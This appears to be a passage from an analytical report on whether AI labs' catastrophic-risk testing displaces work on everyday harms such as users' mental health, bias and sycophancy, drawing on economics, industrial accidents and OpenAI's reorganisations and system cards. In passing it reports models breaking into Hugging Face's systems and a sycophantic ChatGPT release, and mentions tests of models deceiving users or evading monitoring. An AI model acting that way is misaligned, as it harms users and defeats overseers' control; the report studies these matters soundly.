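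Regulators can push a lab towards whichever tests the law requires, if they enforce that law. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007) describes a BP oil refinery in Texas City where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Maintenance spending there rose in 2004, largely because of environmental requirements and earlier accidents. But the refinery was 13 years late on a study of its pressure-relief system that federal safety rules also required.

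A harm can also get little attention when no other work has crowded it out. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found only 10 papers on threats to cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They suggest that researchers and companies prefer to work on harms that regulations cover, that affect sales, that are easy to identify or that seem likely to allow quick progress, and that academics tend to follow industry. They say this explanation is largely their own perception. If they're right, mental health might have been just as neglected even if nobody had ever tested a model for weapons risks.

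### Rewards for what a lab can measure

One kind of work may also crowd out the other because of how a lab rewards its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher's pay might depend on pupils' test scores, and the tests might cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The teacher then earns more by spending time on basic skills, so pupils get fewer hours of everything else.

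In the simplest version of the model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, and only the measured task earns a bonus. The worker then puts all their effort into that task. If the employer can't do without the other task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even when the available measure is a good one. (The model assumes that people will do some work willingly for a fixed wage.)

The general formula for the best bonus has this numerator:

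B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much the worker's cost of extra effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for the worker's energy (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

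In an AI lab, this would favour catastrophic-risk evaluation if executives have promised to report scores against published thresholds and nobody has a comparable score for the harm done by months of a chatbot's flattery. Everyday-harm work would benefit instead if managers see weekly counts of complaints and flagged conversations, since nobody can count the catastrophes they have prevented. It can also distort choices within either kind of work. For example, a lab may prefer giving a model a virology exam to running a slow study of whether novices could make a pathogen with the model's help.

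Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies include weaker bonuses and separate jobs for measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Labs already have separate teams for much of this work, so a biologist has little chance to neglect suicidal users in favour of virology scores, but the executive who divides the budget between the teams could. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) warns of a similar problem in training, where rewarding an AI system only for what developers can measure may make it worse at what they can't.

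At BP's Texas City refinery, everyday safety work was the easier kind to measure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that managers tried to improve safety from 2002 to 2005, but concentrated on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while protection against major accidents got worse. CBS News reported that an independent panel said BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

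This fits the multitask argument well, but BP had also ordered a 25% cut in the refineries' fixed spending after taking over the site in 1999, and asked for another 25% in 2004. The refinery kept the outdated equipment that released the flammable liquid partly because of cost. Preventing falls costs far less than replacing such equipment, so the cuts probably mattered more than the attention to falls.

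British family doctors provide a better test of how large the multitask effect is. From 2004 the National Health Service tied 20–25% of their practices' income to more than 150 measures of care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared later care with what earlier trends predicted. After one year, the median rewarded measure was 6.1 percentage points above its trend, and the median of 19 unrewarded measures was exactly on trend. After three years, the rewarded measures were 0.7 points above trend and the unrewarded ones were 1.9 points below. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict the decline in unrewarded care, but it was small and took more than a year to appear. A study of an AI lab could easily miss an effect like this if it ended a few months after the lab adopted a new testing rule.

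### What it means for the two to be complements

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the other. Let f(c, e) be the value of the harm a lab prevents, where c is its effort on catastrophic risk and e its effort on everyday harm, and let each be either low (0) or high (1). The two are complements if

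f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

The two kinds of work are complements if extra catastrophic-risk work is worth at least as much when the lab also does a lot of everyday-harm work as when it does little. Suppose high effort on either one alone prevents 10 units of harm, and high effort on both prevents 25 because the teams share a monitoring system. Adding the catastrophic-risk work then prevents 15 more units if the everyday-harm team is already at work, and 10 if it isn't. The relation is symmetric, so catastrophic-risk work raises the value of everyday-harm work by the same amount.

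Complements can still crowd each other out. If the lab in this example can put high effort into only one kind of work, it has to choose between them, even though high effort on both would prevent 25 units of harm. Without such a limit, complements tend to grow and shrink together.

But the two kinds of work can grow together without being complements. A rich lab, or one with a cautious chief executive, might expand both teams even if neither helped the other. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that such hidden differences between firms can bias several common tests. A sound test needs an outside influence that changes how much of each practice a firm adopts but is unrelated to the hidden benefits the firm gets from it. A new law that requires biological testing might qualify, unless lawmakers passed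 it together with new rules on chatbots and teenagers.

We also can't assume that two sensible practices will help each other. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, reviewed 73 studies of complementarity in organisations. Studies of two or three individual practices had mixed results, while studies of whole systems of practices mostly found a benefit.

### What each answer predicts

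| Answer | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk evaluation crowds out everyday-harm work | When a law or a new danger forces more catastrophic-risk testing, everyday-harm work loses staff or testing time compared with its earlier trend | Everyday-harm work stays on or above its trend |
| Everyday-harm work crowds out catastrophic-risk evaluation | After lawsuits or scandals about users, catastrophic-risk tests lose staff, start later or disappear | Catastrophic-risk testing stays on or above its trend |
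| They are complements | More of one makes the other cheaper or more effective, for example because teams reuse tools or fix problems that the other team found | Extra work on one makes no difference to the cost or results of the other |
| Commercial pressure limits both | Both shrink when a rival is about to launch or money is short, and recover when the pressure eases | Both keep their staff and testing time in a race to launch |

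Crowding out and commercial pressure are the hardest to tell apart, because commercial pressure can set the size of the budget that the teams compete for. It would help to know how a lab would spend the money if it cancelled a weapons test. The test is crowding out the everyday-harm team's work if that team would get the money, but if the lab would spend it on launching earlier, cancelling the test would not help users in distress.

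The most direct evidence would be a lab's internal plans, especially staffing requests that managers turned down and the reasons they gave. Labs rarely publish these. Outsiders can compare a team with its own earlier trend, as Ho and colleagues did with doctors, or compare a lab that had a scandal with one that didn't. Both methods work less well for AI labs than for doctors' practices. Labs change so fast that a trend from two years ago may be a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. There are also only a few labs, and they watch one another, so a lab that has had no scandal may still hire psychologists because a competitor has just been sued.

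## Where do labs' staff, computing power and time go?

No AI lab appears to publish a safety budget that separates catastrophic risks from everyday harm. Outsiders have to estimate the split from company statements, leaked documents and former employees' accounts, and most of these sources concern OpenAI. They document fairly well which teams OpenAI has created, merged and closed, but they seldom give the teams' sizes, so any estimate of how effort has shifted is rough.

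### Computing power for controlling advanced AI

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. The New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

The two percentages may not be shares of the same total. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and gave itself four years to provide it, so a slow start wouldn't have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint matches the magazine's reporting, so the shortfall is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

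The missing computing power is unlikely to have gone to everyday-harm work, which needs little of it. Simulating thousands of conversations with distressed users takes much less computing power than training a new model or running ChatGPT for the public. Superalignment was a research team and didn't run the tests before each release, so OpenAI could have withheld computing power from it and still checked every model for weapons knowledge.

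Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, made a broader complaint in Fortune (2024). He thought the company was sidelining people who worked on preparedness and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His worries began before November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and soon took him back. Three directors who cared about this kind of safety lost their seats, which Kokotajlo said "sealed the deal". He also said he couldn't see what was going on behind the scenes, so his account is better evidence of how safety staff felt than of why the leadership acted as it did.

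### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. When a journalist asked about this, a company spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted just under three weeks, which suggests that outside testers now sometimes get longer than a few days, but not much longer.

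Better software could account for some of the cut in testing time without making the tests worse, because a program can put hundreds of exam questions to a model and mark the answers within hours. But software can't speed up a study in which novices attempt laboratory work, or quickly show how two months of daily conversation with a chatbot affect a person. Short deadlines therefore favour automated tests over slow studies of people, for both catastrophic and everyday harms. In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, and it later admitted that it had not caught the model's faults before launch.

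The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that release dates limit catastrophic-risk work. It reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

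In this case the executives wanted the tests done, and quickly. A lab could show an outsider a full list of completed evaluations and still have rushed the work of making them safe to run, so counting tests would not reveal this kind of cut.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI reorganised its safety work twice in the summer of 2026. In July its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second such merger in less than two years. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems.

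The second change is disputed. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with different groups responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said its technology now needed stronger safeguards and that the change would integrate safety and security more deeply with research and model development.

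An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report on 18 August, telling the news site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*, which had presented the closure as fact, and conceded that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

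Both accounts describe separate leaders handling separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether the result still counts as a team. Constantin originally worried that no single group would consider all the dangers together any more. This could matter if, for example, a model's hacking skills made its knowledge of biology more dangerous, since each specialist might judge their own part acceptable. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could provide that overview. But Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the advisory group in 2025, also left the company in July.

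The reorganisation is weak evidence that OpenAI now does less catastrophic-risk evaluation, because the company restricted GPT-6 Astra and ran biological tests on the next model afterwards. The number of such reorganisations is a stronger reason for worry. Calcalist lists two teams that OpenAI closed earlier, for AGI readiness and mission alignment. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company reassigned the mission alignment staff in February 2026 and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". By mid-August Achiam had left too. Specialists who keep changing managers probably lose time and influence even if their number stays the same.

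### The people who read flagged conversations

When a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI's software passes the conversation to what the company called "a small team" that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from December 2026, describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages. Sarah, a former reader, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. She may know only part of the operation, but she and OpenAI agree that the team is small.

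OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in trouble give an idea of the workload. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, so this amounts to about 560,000 people in the first group and about 1.2 million in each of the other two.

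If a reviewer can read 200 conversations a day, or 1,000 in a working week, reading one conversation from each user who expressed suicidal intent would take 1,200 full-time reviewers. OpenAI has never proposed this, and many of those users would object to a stranger reading their messages. But at that rate a small team could cover only a fraction of the cases, and the software that chooses which conversations reviewers see matters more than a few extra reviewers would.

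OpenAI also began giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context to help it handle sensitive conversations. OpenAI reported that, in its tests, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Unlike a reviewer's work, a change like this reaches every user at once. Staff numbers are therefore a poor measure of effort, because a few engineers working on the default model may prevent more harm than a large team of reviewers.

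Having more staff to read conversations wouldn't have solved every problem. In June 2025 a user in British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar, spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and that management decided against it. Months later Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a school shooting. OpenAI had found the account and had enough people to debate it at length, so the failure was in the decision.

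Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, child sexual abuse material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

In this case, distressed users competed for the investigators' time with harms that people commit against each other, not with virology. OpenAI still invests in this work. In June 2026, members of its intelligence and investigations staff presented their findings on foreign interference in American debates about AI at an event that OpenAI (2026) hosted, and in November OpenAI announced support for police who investigate child abuse. Even if a lab stopped testing for biological weapons, it would still have to divide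 its investigators between looking for propagandists and looking for people in crisis.

### The people who decide how ChatGPT answers

Several people responsible for how ChatGPT treats its users have left or changed teams. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was merging its model behaviour team of about 14 people into the larger group that refines models after initial training. Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who helped shape ChatGPT's responses to people in mental-health crises, announced that she would leave at the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August 2026 after about a year in the job, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

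These events are too different to be added up into a retreat from everyday harm. The merger could have helped, since 14 specialists inside the group that does the training may achieve more than 14 outside it. But they may also find it harder to object to a launch when their own manager is responsible for it. A departure leaves a vacancy, which the company may fill quickly or not at all. None of these reports establishes how many people worked on mental health before and after the changes.

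The outside specialists who advise OpenAI can't fully replace such staff. They can describe a good answer to a suicidal teenager, but they can't argue for it every day, as an employee can, with colleagues who want something else.

### Other labs

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish how they divide their safety staff either, so outsiders can't rank the labs on this. The best available comparison is of how companies have treated teams that caused them trouble. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which employees raise concerns, and the company then disbands their team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer saw this pattern at Meta, where it led to Frances Haugen's disclosures. It saw a slightly different form on Google's AI ethics team after Timnit Gebru's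 dismissal, and then the pattern again at OpenAI.

Haugen had worked on political misinformation and Gebru on bias, both everyday harms, while the OpenAI employees were mostly worried about catastrophe. If the same thing happens to both groups, rivalry between them isn't a good explanation. A simpler explanation is that managers don't like teams whose job is to find reasons to delay a product. These three cases can't show how common this is, because they were chosen for ending badly, and a safety team that got what it asked for would not have produced a whistleblower.

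### What outside evaluators may examine

Outsiders could settle some of these questions if a lab gave them access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of their review. It covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

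A review like that can establish what a model did and which alarms failed, but three people with a few days on site can't find out whether the security team had asked for more staff the year before. Their remit covered only the chosen week, so it excluded the decisions about deadlines that the New York Times later described.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements on embedded assessments, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, go further. They cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which don't exclude everyday harm. A safeguard can protect a suicidal user as well as stop a weapon maker, and Transluce and Goodfire develop general methods for understanding what models do and why. But all four organisations come from the study of advanced AI and its risks, and none is a mental-health organisation. An assessor who checks whether monitoring works might also learn how many people respond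 to its alarms, but this would reveal far less than an audit of OpenAI's safety spending.

Much of what the public knows about the people who read distressing conversations has come from journalists talking to former staff, while catastrophic-risk evaluators have negotiated access to the labs. This difference could distort what outsiders believe about both kinds of work. The evaluators see more, but on terms the company has agreed to. Journalists choose their own questions and tend to hear from people who were unhappy.

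### Money from foundations and governments

Funding figures are easier to find outside the labs. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. Funders have also pledged large sums for work on present harms. In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for purposes such as protecting democracy and workers' rights and holding AI companies accountable. In October 2025, a coalition called Humanity AI, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years.

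These figures make it unlikely that alarm about extinction has used up philanthropic support, but they don't show that present harms get more money. They cover different periods, Open Philanthropy had made many other grants, and much of the foundations' money will go to subjects such as education and the arts that have little to do with harm to chatbot users. The donors are also largely different. A foundation devoted to workers' rights would probably not have paid for research on superintelligence, so a grant for one kind of work needn't reduce funding for the other. In the terms of the earlier staffing example, g is probably closer to 1 among foundations than inside a lab.

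Catastrophic-risk evaluation and everyday harm mitigation can compete more directly for public money, because a government body has one budget and one set of instructions. In April 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those instructions also covered fraud and child sexual abuse, so ministers drew the line between security and other concerns. Research on biased hiring software therefore fit the institute's remit less well than research on child abuse images.

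### Does one side gain when the other loses?

The closest thing to a direct transfer between the two kinds of work happened at OpenAI in 2023. Dave Willner, who ran its trust and safety division (the usual name for work against abuse and other everyday harms), left in July. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Superalignment and Preparedness dealt mainly with catastrophic risks.

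Safety Systems took charge of deploying current models safely, so what looks like crowding out may be the older work continuing under a new name. OpenAI had also announced Superalignment by the time Willner left. Without staff numbers, it is impossible to tell whether anyone working on harassment or self-harm lost a post to a specialist in catastrophic risk. Any gains Superalignment made were brief, because the team lasted less than a year.

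The departures of 2026 fit the idea of a rivalry even less well. Heidecke had overseen both the general training of models to behave well and the tests for dangerous capabilities, so both kinds of work lost a leader when he went. The head of ethics left a month later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the company also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy over roughly the same period. OpenAI was preparing to go public and wanted to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One of Axios's sources called the changes a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If so, the safety managers left as part of a general clear-out, which doesn't imply a decision to spend less on safety.

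Product work seems more likely to have taken resources from both catastrophic-risk evaluation and everyday harm mitigation. The executives who hurried the security tests were trying to meet a release date. In early 2025, researchers studying heavy users of ChatGPT thought of adding a reminder to take a break during very long sessions. According to the New York Times investigation, as reposted by the MIT Media Lab, they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and poorly designed, which may have been a fair objection. OpenAI acted on the suggestion only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

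A reminder to take a break needs almost no computing power and very little engineering, so spending on biological-risk evaluations can't explain why it lost out. It did require a company that wanted people to use its product to tell some of them to stop.

The gap is larger still in the number of people OpenAI pays to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to describe a programme in which people read ChatGPT users' messages, some of them highly personal, to improve the company's models. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the number of contractors at hundreds. The comparison with the "small team" that reviews threats is imperfect, because contractors are cheaper than trained investigators, the jobs need different skills, and some of the improvements may make the model safer. Still, OpenAI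 could evidently find and pay hundreds of people to read chats to improve its product, so neither a shortage of readers nor the cost of weapons tests explains why the threat-review team stayed small.

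## What do labs test for and publish?

Labs keep their safety budgets private, but they publish many of their test results. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra with a system card more than 70 pages long. If weapons tests were displacing tests for everyday harm, the everyday tests in these documents should become fewer or less thorough as the weapons tests increase.

Three research groups have counted what labs and academics publish. All three found large gaps in the coverage of everyday harm, but only one also counted weapons risks. Publications are an incomplete record of testing, because labs can withhold embarrassing results.

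### How much detail developers give

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. The later sources were mostly by third parties and included peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards.

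The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 for its detail on each subject. A report got 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 if a reader could understand how the developer had reached the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64.

The gap is probably real, but these averages exaggerate it. The third-party average must leave out subjects that a paper never set out to cover, because a paper about bias that got 0 for the other six subjects couldn't average more than 0.43. The developers' average includes their zeros, so a developer that reported perfectly on two subjects and ignored five would average only 0.86. Reuel and colleagues also searched for papers subject by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which tend to explain their methods. They didn't assess whether anyone's tests were sound. The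 scores are therefore good evidence that developers leave many subjects out, but much weaker evidence that outsiders test better.

The overall figure of 0.77 is a little puzzling too. For reports released with a model, the same paper gives averages of 0.56 for companies, 0.56 for non-profits, 0.77 for universities and 0.36 for governments, and its quarterly figures work out at about 0.56 for all 186 reports. The higher overall figure may include what developers published later. Non-profit developers probably do much less weapons testing than companies, yet they didn't report on social impacts in any more detail.

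The scores changed a lot over time, as these selected quarters show:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Q2 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

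Different developers release models in different quarters, and four models are too few for a reliable baseline. Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

In the last quarter, scores for bias rose to more than triple the previous quarter's, and scores for sensitive content more than doubled, while environmental reporting kept falling. With only 11 models, the increases could reflect which developers released models that summer, or they could be the start of a recovery.

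These findings can't show that labs shifted effort from bias to biology, because the study left out weapons evaluations. The researchers looked at joint evaluation reports by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they covered subjects like biosecurity. To test for crowding out, someone would have to score the same 186 reports for weapons tests and check whether developers that added those tests cut back on bias tests more than developers that didn't.

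### Why developers leave results out

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One person at a company said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias wasn't a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Someone at another company thought firms had stopped publishing environmental figures because the subject had become sensitive and they didn't want to look bad.

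Hate speech and other toxic output get more attention, according to a third interviewee, because companies worry about their reputation and already treat such output as a business risk. Bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them. Toxic output is also easier to define. Interviewees described the other subjects as nebulous and said that designing new measures for them took a very long time. One person at a non-profit didn't have the researchers to do this work.

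The paper does not list losing staff to weapons testing among the reasons. This is slight evidence against crowding out, but the interviews were about social impacts, so people may not have thought to mention other work. People who test for bias may also not know what else the managers considered funding. The ten anonymous interviewees, mostly from Europe and North America, can't represent the whole industry.

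The fall in environmental reporting is the hardest to explain by competition for testers. A developer doesn't need virologists or psychologists to publish how much electricity it used to train a model. Emissions can be difficult to report because they depend on where a data centre gets its power, and some providers of computing power won't disclose the location. But developers reported much more in 2022, when this was no easier. A change in what companies want the public to know seems a better explanation, and it could also account for part of the decline in reporting on bias.

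If regulation is one of the few things that make companies run evaluations, weaker regulation should lead to fewer evaluations. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a wave of deregulation in 2025, including a European Commission proposal in November to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The interviews took place too early to capture any effect of that proposal.

### What researchers choose to study

System cards cover particular products, so research papers give a better idea of which problems a company's scientists find worth working on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers picked out 1,178 papers on safety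 and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

The companies' safety research focused on alignment, meaning work to make models behave as intended, and on testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias were much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues blame this difference on commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, which they think has led companies to look for danger inside the model and neglect what happens once people use it.

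They blame existential risk, which is a version of the distraction argument, but their categories are too broad to confirm it. Alignment research includes training a chatbot to be polite and studying why it flatters people, and testing and evaluation covers much more than weapons. A company could publish a great deal on both topics without doing any catastrophic-risk work.

The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or factual errors. This figure comes from a separate keyword search of the titles and abstracts of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, which found about 67 on these topics. Most of the 1,527 papers weren't about safety, so the 4% isn't a share of safety research. At the universities the figure was 6%, or 217 of 3,578 papers.

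University researchers don't have to test a model for weapons risks before a launch date, yet they wrote about these areas only slightly more often than company researchers did. Something other than weapons testing must be keeping the numbers low, unless academics neglect these areas mainly because companies do.

The search found particularly few papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion, sycophancy and addictive design, with six from companies and 16 from universities. None of them dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and some were about reward hacking, which often has nothing to do with users. But the listed keywords don't include suicide, psychosis or depression, so the search may have missed papers about people in crisis.

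The data provides limited evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, so the company averages mostly reflect Google's work. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where labs publish many of their tests. Publication may also be falling, since the companies and universities released fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, possibly because it wanted to keep findings from competitors.

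The 10 conference papers on cognitive and mental health that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted for 2025 also came from a keyword search. They found only two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to a machine. The number of AI safety papers at those conferences more than tripled, from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%), but very few researchers took up mental health.

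Their study is also the only one of the three to look for both kinds of risk in the same company documents. They searched system cards and technical reports from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Discrimination and hate speech came up from the beginning, and weapons and cybersecurity became more prominent in the last two years. Mental health, addiction and deskilling got little attention throughout.

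That pattern is hard to interpret because coverage of mental health was already close to zero, so it couldn't fall much as coverage of weapons rose. Any crowding out could only have kept it from growing, which is harder to detect than a decline. The method is also crude, since it counts a promise to work on a problem as attention to it, just like an actual evaluation. The researchers call their findings a baseline and say a full analysis would need formal audits.

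The interviews by Reuel and colleagues lend some support to three of the five explanations that Chalkidis and Søgaard offer for the neglect: regulation, sales and how easy a harm is to identify. Identifying harm is partly a technical problem. A program can detect a slur in a single message, but it may need to follow a long conversation, or several, to detect that someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot. If this is the main obstacle, better tests should lead labs to report more on mental health, even while they test more for weapons.

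### OpenAI's system cards since October 2025

In October 2025, just as data collection for the social-impact study was ending, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card with new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It used them to compare the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6.

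The GPT-6 Astra card covered both subjects in September, and the same kinds of tests appear in two October documents about other models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those documents also include results from a set of mental-health conversations that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts and released in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

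Some tests in the GPT-6 Astra card check more than whether the model refuses a bad request. In one set of conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the user's intention, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. OpenAI also tested the model's safety for teenagers in six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and challenges.

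Labs also continued to develop their weapons tests during this period. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the High and Critical levels of biological risk, and others on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to Turner, it covers biological capabilities on pages 7 to 22 and includes tests Turner hadn't seen before. In one, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a way to check its results.

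The following table compares the two cards by subject:

| Subject | What OpenAI reports | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, measured against the thresholds of the Preparedness Framework; attempts to trick the model into helping | 16 pages on biology alone in the GPT-6.2 card |
| Autonomy and human control | Whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring; whether it could speed up AI research | About 50 pages on alignment and monitoring in the GPT-6 Astra card, some of them on tests by outsiders |
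| Mental health | Long conversations with simulated users; ambiguous signs of self-harm; emotional reliance | Less than a page on the simulated conversations in the GPT-6 Astra card |
| Sycophancy | Tests of emotional reliance come closest | No section of its own among the GPT-6 Astra card's tests of model safety and health |
| Harassment | The image tests include a score for hate | No section of its own among the same tests |
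| Bias | Unfair treatment of different groups is not the subject of any section on model safety or health in the GPT-6 Astra card | None in those sections |

OpenAI may have tested for these harms without giving them their own sections. Its general tests with difficult prompts cover several categories and may well include harassment. But although OpenAI published dozens of pages on whether GPT-6 Astra can evade monitoring, a reader who wants to know whether it treats job applicants differently by race has no obvious place to look.

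Page counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a test of whether a model hides its reasoning needs long explanations and examples, while a set of scores for eating disorders fits into one row. The two kinds of work also overlap. OpenAI put a test of whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken into the alignment chapter, though such deception is a problem for anyone who uses ChatGPT to look something up.

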